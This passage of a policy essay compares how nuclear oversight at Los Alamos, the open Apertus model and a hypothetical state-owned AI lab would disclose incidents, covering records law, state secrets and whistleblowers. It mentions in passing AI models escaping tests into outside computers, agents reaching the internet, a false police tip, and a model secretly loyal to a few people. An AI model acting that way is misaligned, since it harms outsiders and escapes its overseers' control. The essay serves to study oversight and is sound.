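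Three weeks is a long wait for someone who lives next to a plutonium building, but AI labs have been slower. The false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police stayed out of the news for 83 days, and OpenAI took more than two months to disclose what its staff had noticed in May. An AI incident that hurts nobody also usually falls below California's reporting threshold, whereas the board's inspectors can report something as small as a missing pipe fitting if they think it matters.

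Outsiders can also combine information from the weekly reports. Nuclear News' *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026) describes the earlier fires, including one that started on a saw blade. It also describes a warning from March, when NNSA's local office refused to accept a glovebox fire hazard study because, among other faults, it had identified the hazards inadequately.

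### An overseer losing access

By the time that article appeared, on 30 July, the board had stopped posting the weekly reports. It said it was working with the Energy Department on a "document sensitivity review process", and the latest Los Alamos report was still from 26 June. Some later material about other sites has come out. For example, ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026) relies on a September staff report about the underground waste repository.

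The board should have five members. It has lacked a quorum since January 2025 and has had only one member, Patricia Lee, since October 2025, according to ANS's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*. Lee's term ends in October 2027. By the summer of 2026, President Trump had announced no nominations, although the White House had asked Congress to raise the board's budget from $42 million to $45 million. Staff can continue much of the work because departing members delegated some of their powers.

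The more serious problem is access. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Secretary of Energy must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. The Secretary may refuse access only to people who lack a security clearance or do not need the access for their duties. DNFSB (2025) told Congress that the department had not denied the board any information in the first half of 2025. A year later there were eight denials in six months, and in its report of 10 July DNFSB (2026) called the board's difficulties "the most significant in its history".

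Most of the eight refusals concern other sites, chiefly the one in Nevada, but one excluded the board's staff from a regular call in which NNSA discusses safety with all its sites. The department has neither supplied nor formally refused some papers that affect Los Alamos more directly, including a draft plan for improving plutonium pit production. The board's inspectors have reason to want that plan because the instructions for it mentioned reducing some safety requirements.

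The department has said that some of the meetings deal with undecided policy or with buildings outside the board's remit. The concern is fair, since managers may speak more freely without an inspector listening. But DNFSB (2026) argued in an April letter to the Secretary that the law lets the board decide what it needs, and the law's wording supports this. The letter also rejected some officials' suggestion that the department need not answer a board without a quorum. The dispute continued in late November, when Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's* that the board could not see unredacted reports or schedules of highly hazardous work in Nevada.

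The Arms Control Association accuses the department of weakening oversight to produce more weapons. The jump from no refusals to eight is hard to explain otherwise, though the association campaigns on nuclear policy and the department would no doubt describe its aims differently. The government's supervision of Los Alamos has also weakened. In May the resident inspectors reported that NNSA's local office had about 75% of its intended staff and expected to lose more, many of them safety overseers. DNFSB added that the staffing target did not reflect the faster pace of work. In a separate letter, DNFSB (2026) reported that some weapons contractors kept working during the last government shutdown with little daily oversight from federal staff.

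Outsiders know about the refusals because the board has to list them for Congress every six months and posts the list. Evaluators invited by AI labs don't have to report refusals. METR published the subjects it had agreed not to examine at OpenAI, but it could have kept quiet about them.

### What the Apertus team published

The team that built Apertus came mainly from Switzerland's two federal technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, or weights. The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) from 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English.

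| | Apertus | The leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published for both sizes | Secret |
| Training data | Scripts for rebuilding it, and some of the smaller datasets | A short summary, as California and the EU require |
| Training code | Published | Secret |
| Intermediate versions | Published | Secret |
| Tests | Results, and the software for running them | Results in a system card; many of the tests stay private |
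| Size and hardware | Parameters as above; up to 4,096 chips | Usually not published for a particular model |
| Ideas that failed | A look back at the final training run and at designs the team dropped | Rarely published |
| Dangerous abilities | About two pages on security and safety, plus appendices | Often dozens of pages |

Some private companies, such as Meta and DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that such companies often reveal little about the training data except the number of tokens.

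The material published by the Apertus team lets outsiders answer questions that have taken years in court elsewhere. The team used only openly available sources and left out websites that had asked AI crawlers to stay away. It also applied the opt-outs it found in January 2025 to older copies of the web, removing pages collected before a site opted out. Authors can check this by inspecting the scripts. To keep the models from memorizing passages, the team used a training method that skips some of the tokens in each passage when correcting the model's predictions. In the team's own tests, the larger model did not reproduce text word for word even after 128 exposures. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat this test, whereas the publishers suing OpenAI had to fight for 20 million chat logs to study the same problem in ChatGPT.

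The intermediate versions are useful for safety research. If a finished model behaves badly, a researcher can test one version after another to find out when the behavior started. Only OpenAI's and Anthropic's own staff can do this with their models.

The private labs publish more about dangerous abilities. One of Anthropic's system cards covers whether a model could help make a biological weapon in much more depth than the Apertus report does, partly because a weaker model needs less testing. The Apertus team does warn that its models can invent facts and produce toxic text, and that nobody should use them without further testing.

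Apertus was built on a far smaller scale than the leading private models. Training the larger version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ computing operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for every token. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a sixteenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The team used up to 4,096 chips, while Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power. When it came out, Apertus did very well against other open models on multilingual tests, but it handles only text and was never competitive with the best private models.

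### Why they differ

Public ownership alone is a poor predictor of how open a lab will be. The Swiss team set out to build an open model (*apertus* is Latin for "open"), and academics build their reputations by publishing. Los Alamos exists partly to develop knowledge that other countries lack, and its staff can go to prison for revealing it.

Money affects what both institutions disclose, though neither lives by selling a product. The Apertus team had no customers or shareholders, so it could describe its failed ideas without losing business. A private lab that did the same would give its rivals free research. The contractor at Los Alamos doesn't compete to sell warheads, but its fee depends partly on its performance review, so it has good reason to play down a fire. The public didn't have to rely on the contractor for news of the June fire because the board had an inspector on the site.

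Outsiders can examine Apertus in detail, but they know little about how its builders behaved while making it, because no inspector sat in on their meetings or recorded any warnings they ignored. The reverse is true at Los Alamos, where readers of the weekly reports learn about a crew's missing fittings but nothing about the weapon. Either arrangement would leave a large gap at a frontier lab, where people have reason to worry about both the model and the managers' conduct.

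### How far each case carries over

A state-owned frontier lab would have models of military value, since a model that can break into a company's systems can presumably break into an enemy's. Its government would probably protect the weights as closely as a warhead design, because it could not take back published weights and a hostile state could use them the same day. The full openness of Apertus is therefore a poor guide to how such a lab would treat its best model. The lab could still follow Apertus in part, for example by describing its data sources, releasing its test software, or publishing an old model's weights once better models were widely available.

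A state-owned AI lab would also serve the public directly, which Los Alamos does only indirectly. If citizens used its models for schoolwork or tax forms, outsiders could test those versions as Gray Swan tests commercial ones, without asking permission, which they can't do with Los Alamos's warheads. They still couldn't test versions reserved for the military or the lab's own research, just as they can't test unreleased models now.

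The weekly reports from Los Alamos are a better model for AI labs, because they describe accidents promptly without giving away a weapon design. An inspector at an AI lab could report that agents had reached the internet on Monday, that an alert had gone off, and that the night shift had missed it. Keeping sensitive details out of such a report would be harder, though. Describing a resin fire reveals nothing about how a warhead works, but describing how a model escaped partly reveals what the model can do and might help someone repeat the escape. METR faced this difficulty in the Hugging Face case and still published a good deal.

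Inspectors at a state-owned AI lab would also have to work differently. At Los Alamos, they can walk to the glovebox and talk to the people who smelled smoke. Most of what goes wrong at an AI lab leaves traces in logs, and Anthropic had to scan hundreds of millions of transcripts to look for break-ins. Fourteen people could not read that many, so they would need their own AI tools and direct access to the lab's records. They would also have fewer allies. New Mexico can threaten the Energy Department because the waste is on its soil, but no state would have the same leverage over a model that misbehaved on a federal computer.

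The events of 2026 are a warning against simply copying the board. The government that owns the lab also nominates the board's members, controls its inspectors' access and helps decide which of their reports are too sensitive to post. A government racing another country to build the best AI would be under at least as much pressure to put production first. The law that created the board already promises it unfettered access, so a stronger promise would probably not help much. An AI inspectorate would need the right to enforce that access in court and to publish its unclassified reports before the lab's owner finishes reviewing them.

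## The same channels if a state owned the lab

In June 2026 several powerful Americans were discussing public ownership of AI companies. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership*, report that Altman asked to meet Senator Sanders and told him he too wanted the public to hold shares, though not the 50% Sanders proposed. President Trump spoke the same week of "a partnership with the American public". His administration had already taken a 10% stake in the chip maker Intel.

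Government ownership of shares would, by itself, change little about disclosure. Intel, in which the U.S. government owns shares, still files its accounts with the SEC, and the public still has no right to request its records. Sanders's bill would go further and take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from names that Congress supplies, would vote the shares. The freedom-of-information law covers a "Government controlled corporation", but lawyers could argue for years about whether half the votes amounts to control. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, lists three main things the bill would do, and none would require companies to publish more.

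Disclosure would change much more if the federal government owned a lab outright and ran it, either with its own employees or, as at Los Alamos, through a contractor.

### Suing the government

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent, a rule called sovereign immunity. Congress has consented to many kinds of case, including, since 1946, claims for compensation for injuries that federal employees cause through carelessness. A judge hears these claims without a jury, and the law generally excludes claims of deceit and claims about decisions that involve a policy judgement. The government would probably argue that how long to test a model is such a decision, and if the judge agreed, the case could end before the plaintiffs saw any internal emails.

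Authors would do better, because a separate statute lets copyright owners seek payment from the government in the Court of Federal Claims. They could still use discovery to find out which books a federal lab had copied, but they could not get an order to stop the copying.

People can sue a contractor more easily than they can sue the government. But a contractor that builds military equipment to the government's specifications can often escape liability if it warned officials of the dangers it knew about. That gives it a reason to be frank with officials, though not with the public.

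The government can also keep evidence out of a case that does go ahead. It may resist a court's order to disclose information if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security (Liu 2009, *The State Secrets Privilege and Other Limits on Litigation Involving Classified Information*). In the leading case, an Air Force bomber crashed in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. A victim's daughter found the declassified report in 2000. It contained little about the secret equipment and a good deal about poor maintenance. The courts would not reopen the case, partly because details of the bomber itself might have been sensitive at the time of the original suit.

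Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege or give it up, and it can step into a lawsuit between private parties to claim it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine*. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover information that newspapers have already printed, if the government has never confirmed it. A court could therefore exclude a leaked memo about a dangerous model even after newspapers had published it.

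*The State Secrets Sidestep* describes a separate rule, from a case about a Civil War spy's pay, that stops courts from hearing certain disputes over secret contracts at all. The Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege* (2011) recounts a Supreme Court ruling from that year that state secrets could leave a defence contractor and the Pentagon with no way to enforce their contract. If a contractor had a dispute with the government over an unsafe model, a judge might never hear the evidence.

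### Budgets in place of a prospectus

A state-owned lab that sold no shares would have no prospectus, but its parent agency would ask Congress for money every year in a public document describing programmes, staff and buildings. Readers could probably learn from it how much the lab wanted to spend on computing power before the money was spent. They would get a less candid account of risk than a prospectus gives, because the agency writes its request to win funds and no investor can sue over what it leaves out. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, but prosecutions are rare.

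If the lab belonged to an intelligence agency, even its spending would be secret. Congress sets intelligence budgets in classified annexes, and the government publishes little more than the totals. The Constitution requires a regular public account of spending, but in 1974 the Supreme Court dismissed a taxpayer's challenge to the CIA's secret budget because he had no standing to sue. Since 2018, federal accounting rules have let agencies alter their published accounts to protect classified information.

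### Asking for the records

The biggest gain from state ownership would be coverage by the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records without giving a reason. The agency is supposed to answer within 20 working days, though difficult requests often take months or years. If it refuses, the requester can sue, and the agency must then justify the refusal in court. Agencies also can't destroy records whenever they like, so a federal lab would have less freedom than OpenAI had to delete a collection of pirated books.

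The act has nine exemptions, four of which matter most here.

| Exemption | What an agency may withhold | Example at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | What a model can do in a cyberattack |
| 3 | Information that another statute protects | Defense Department technology that needs an export licence, even if unclassified |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information from outside the government | A chip supplier's prices |
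| 5 | Internal advice before a decision, and exchanges with lawyers | A safety team's memo against using a model |

Exemption 4 would not cover training methods developed by the lab's own federal employees, because it protects only information that the government gets from someone else. A federal lab would lose the main legal basis for private labs' secrecy, unless Congress passed a new secrecy statute. Exemption 5 would be a bigger obstacle for requesters. It protects opinions and recommendations for 25 years but generally not facts, so a requester might get the log of what a model did but not the argument about what to do next. A memo like Sutskever's about Altman would probably stay secret, and a private diary like Brockman's would not count as an agency record. A lawsuit would still be a better way to find out what managers were thinking.

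Exemption 1 depends on classification, the government's formal restriction of information to people with security clearances. Under a 2009 executive order, officials may classify information on certain subjects if its release could be expected to damage national security. These include the capabilities and weaknesses of systems that bear on national security, a description that fits a frontier model well. Officials may not classify something to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment, but they make that judgement themselves and courts seldom overrule them. An agency can classify a record after someone has requested it, with senior approval, and can refuse to confirm that a record exists. Most classified records of lasting historical value become public after 25 years, with exceptions for the most sensitive.

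If a contractor ran the lab, the public might have no right to many of its records. The act covers records that an agency created or obtained and controls. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not cover the raw data of a federally funded diabetes study, because the private researchers held the data and the agency had never obtained them. The Energy Department has a more generous rule. If its contract makes the records government property, the public can request them even while the contractor holds them. So the public's access to an AI lab's logs could depend on one contract clause, which a government that preferred secrecy could leave out.

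### Hearings and auditors

OpenAI could largely ignore letters from members of Congress. A federal lab would find that harder because it would need money from Congress every year. The GAO, Congress's auditor, can examine almost any federal programme and publishes most of its reports. Most large agencies also have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can demand the agency's documents. This oversight depends on political support, however. A committee whose majority belongs to the president's party may not want to hold a hearing, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

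Oversight of secret programmes is less public. The GAO cannot sue to get records of intelligence activities, and the intelligence committees of Congress usually meet in private, though they sometimes publish what they find. In 2014 the Senate's committee released a summary, about 500 pages long, of its report on the CIA's detention and torture of terrorism suspects, 12 years after the programme began. The full report, more than 6,000 pages long, is still classified.

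### Employees with and without clearances

An engineer at an unclassified federal lab would have more legal protection when talking to a reporter than an engineer at OpenAI. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most federal employees who reveal lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They can tell anyone, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a journalist in 2003 that the government was taking marshals off overnight trips to save money, just after a warning about hijackings. In 2015, nearly nine years after his agency fired him, the Supreme Court ruled in his favour because an agency regulation, not a statute, had forbidden the disclosure.

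A contractor's employees have narrower protection. The law protects them when they report similar wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general or certain managers, but not when they go to the press.

Classified work restricts employees far more. They sign a lifelong promise of secrecy and must submit anything they write about their work for review. Giving defence secrets to a reporter can bring ten years in prison, and the law has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Employees can still report concerns through official routes. An intelligence agency employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings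 with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible. Congress learned of the complaint because the inspector general wrote to the committees, and the public read it about six weeks after the employee filed it.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes stronger reporting channels for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Technical staff would have a dissent channel in which concerns have to be resolved, and a representative could speak for them to keep them anonymous. A whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Teams would report on their models at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. The reports would go to the project's board, chosen officials,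 internal auditors and a risk-monitoring team. These measures would probably help bad news reach the people in charge, but everyone receiving the reports would be inside the project or the government.

### SB 53, the AI Act and system cards

SB 53 would probably not bind a federal lab. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a "person" who has trained a frontier model, and it does not specify whether that includes a government. Its heavier duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, and a lab funded by Congress might have no revenue. The Constitution is a bigger obstacle, because it bars a state from regulating the federal government unless Congress clearly allows it. Congress has allowed it for hazardous waste, which is why New Mexico has some power over Los Alamos, and it could do the same for AI incidents.

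The EU's AI Act gives governments less special treatment. It covers public as well as private bodies, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, but exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever runs them. The exemption, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, refers to "AI systems" and does not mention general-purpose models. A military lab would surely argue that it also covers the model inside the system. A model that also handled tax returns would be harder to exempt. Verfassungsblog points out that even national security and ordinary public security are hard to distinguish.

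The EU AI Act has no general exemption for foreign governments. Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* mentions an exemption only for authorities working under police and judicial cooperation agreements. An American agency that offered its model to Europeans would therefore legally come under the Act, though it is hard to imagine the Commission fining the US government or inspecting its computers. If the agency kept the model in the United States, it would have no obligations to the AI Office.

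Whether a state-owned lab published system cards would depend on government policy. One president could order a card for every model, and the next could cancel the order. Governments have already both published and withheld information about their AI work. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on its own mishap with Claude, while the Trump administration did not release its framework for evaluating frontier models.

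### One test failure at three labs

Suppose an unreleased model escapes from a test and gets into a university's computers. The lab's engineers find out nine days later. Nobody is hurt, and the university has not noticed anything. The table shows what would probably happen if the lab were a private company in California, a federal lab doing unclassified work, or a federal lab doing classified work.

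| | Private lab | State-owned, unclassified | State-owned, classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to California | Probably not required, as nobody was hurt | Probably not required | Probably not required |
| Public report by the lab | Voluntary | Voluntary, unless Congress or the president orders it | Very unlikely |
| Request for records | No right to them | Logs and dates, with advice and security details removed | Refusal, perhaps without confirming that the records exist |
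| Lawsuit, if the university finds out | Discovery, usually under a protective order | No jury; may fail before discovery | The government can withhold evidence as a state secret |
| Financial documents | A mention, if the lab has public investors and the failure is material | Perhaps a request for money to fix the problem | The same request in a secret annex |
| Employee tells a reporter | Risk of a lawsuit | Protection for a federal employee if the danger is substantial and specific | Risk of prison |
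| Employee tells an official | Protection in some cases | Protection in most cases | Protection through approved routes only |
| Legislators and auditors | Letters, or a subpoena if a committee agrees | Public hearings and audits | Closed hearings and classified audits |
| When the public learns | Within days if the lab chooses, otherwise perhaps never | Within months or a few years, if someone asks | Perhaps after decades |

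The unclassified state lab is the most open of the three if its managers want to keep quiet. A reporter could request every incident report from July without knowing that anything had happened, whereas Musk's lawyers needed a legal claim and had to learn that a memo was obtainable before they could get it. But a private lab that is willing to disclose can do so much faster, as OpenAI did when it admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion sooner than almost any records request would have produced an answer.

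An unclassified state lab could also start classifying some of its reports. A report that a model broke into a university reveals that the model can break into things, which is a plausible reason to classify the report. Reports of trivial failures would probably stay unclassified, so the public would be least likely to hear about the serious ones.

### Would public ownership make a lab accountable?

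People who favour public AI expect it to be more accountable because its builders answer to voters. In *How to build AI for democracy*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders note that a public developer has no shareholders to please. They want public models alongside private ones to set a "competitive baseline for transparency" that companies would have to match. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* lists public accountability as one of three essential features of public AI. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) argue that a government that employed its own AI experts could better judge private companies' systems. The AI Office and California would both benefit from such experts.

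Voters can hold a lab to account only if they can see what it does. That seems realistic for a model that helps decide benefit claims, and Apertus shows that public institutions can publish almost everything about a model. Schneier (2024), in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, claims only that transparency and political oversight can "in principle" guarantee more democratic results. A government is less likely to be transparent about a model the more dangerous it is. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that "a weapon of mass destruction like artificial intelligence" cannot be left to oligarchs. If the comparison is right, a government that took over the technology would classify it, as the US government did with the atomic bomb. Sitaraman and Pascal's proposal has a milder version of this problem because they also argue from national security, though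 much of what they propose is ordinary public computing and data.

Senator Sanders objects to billionaires deciding the future of AI "behind closed doors". His commission might be somewhat more open. A 1976 law generally requires federal commissions of this kind to meet in public. But it lets them close meetings to protect trade secrets or national security, and a commission that controlled AI companies would often have one of those reasons.

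People who fear state control worry about a single national project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging the West's projects would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose malpractice, and would make it easier to build a model that was secretly loyal to a few people. The merged project could adopt checks and balances as a policy, but it would have no rivals to punish it for dropping them, so its leaders could abandon them more easily. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that a national project might have the best security, since it could vet its staff strictly, but warns that someone could use its concentrated power to undermine democracy.

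The events at Los Alamos support the point about policy. The law promised the nuclear safety board unfettered access, and the Energy Department still refused it information. The point about rivals is weaker. Musk did expose OpenAI's early history, but no rival lab revealed the Hugging Face intrusion. The argument also assumes there is only one project. If a state lab worked beside private competitors, as Schneier and Sanders want, there would still be outside experts. A general case against state involvement, such as the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, has to address that milder proposal as well as a takeover.

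Forethought calls the overall effect of centralising very unclear. Another Forethought essay, *AGI and World Government*, argues that if AGI might lead to a world government, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to build AGI first, under a temporary arrangement. The governments in a coalition could monitor one another, which might make internal reports more honest. But the public might not see those reports, because allies usually promise not to release each other's secrets without permission.

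### Private labs that do classified work

Some companies already have both commercial and state secrets, although both sides tend to compare a private lab with a state one. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A month earlier Anthropic had announced versions of Claude for agencies that handle classified information.

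An agency that received a request for records of such work could withhold the company's methods as confidential business information and the military's uses as classified. SEC rules forbid a company to put classified information in a prospectus. SB 53's exceptions for federal activity and federal contracts might apply too. If one company sued another over the work, the government could step in and claim the state-secrets privilege. An engineer who spoke to a reporter could face a lawsuit from the employer and prosecution by the government, though a contractor's employees can take some complaints to an inspector general or Congress.

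Classification could also extend to research that no agency funded. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses letting government agencies classify AI research done outside government, within constitutional limits. It notes that physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began withholding results that might have sped up the development of an atomic bomb before the military asked them to. Some AI researchers might welcome such a scheme for the same reason.

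Anthropic and the government argued in public about the military uses the company refused to allow, so outsiders know what those uses are. A lab that allowed them could leave the details in a classified contract.
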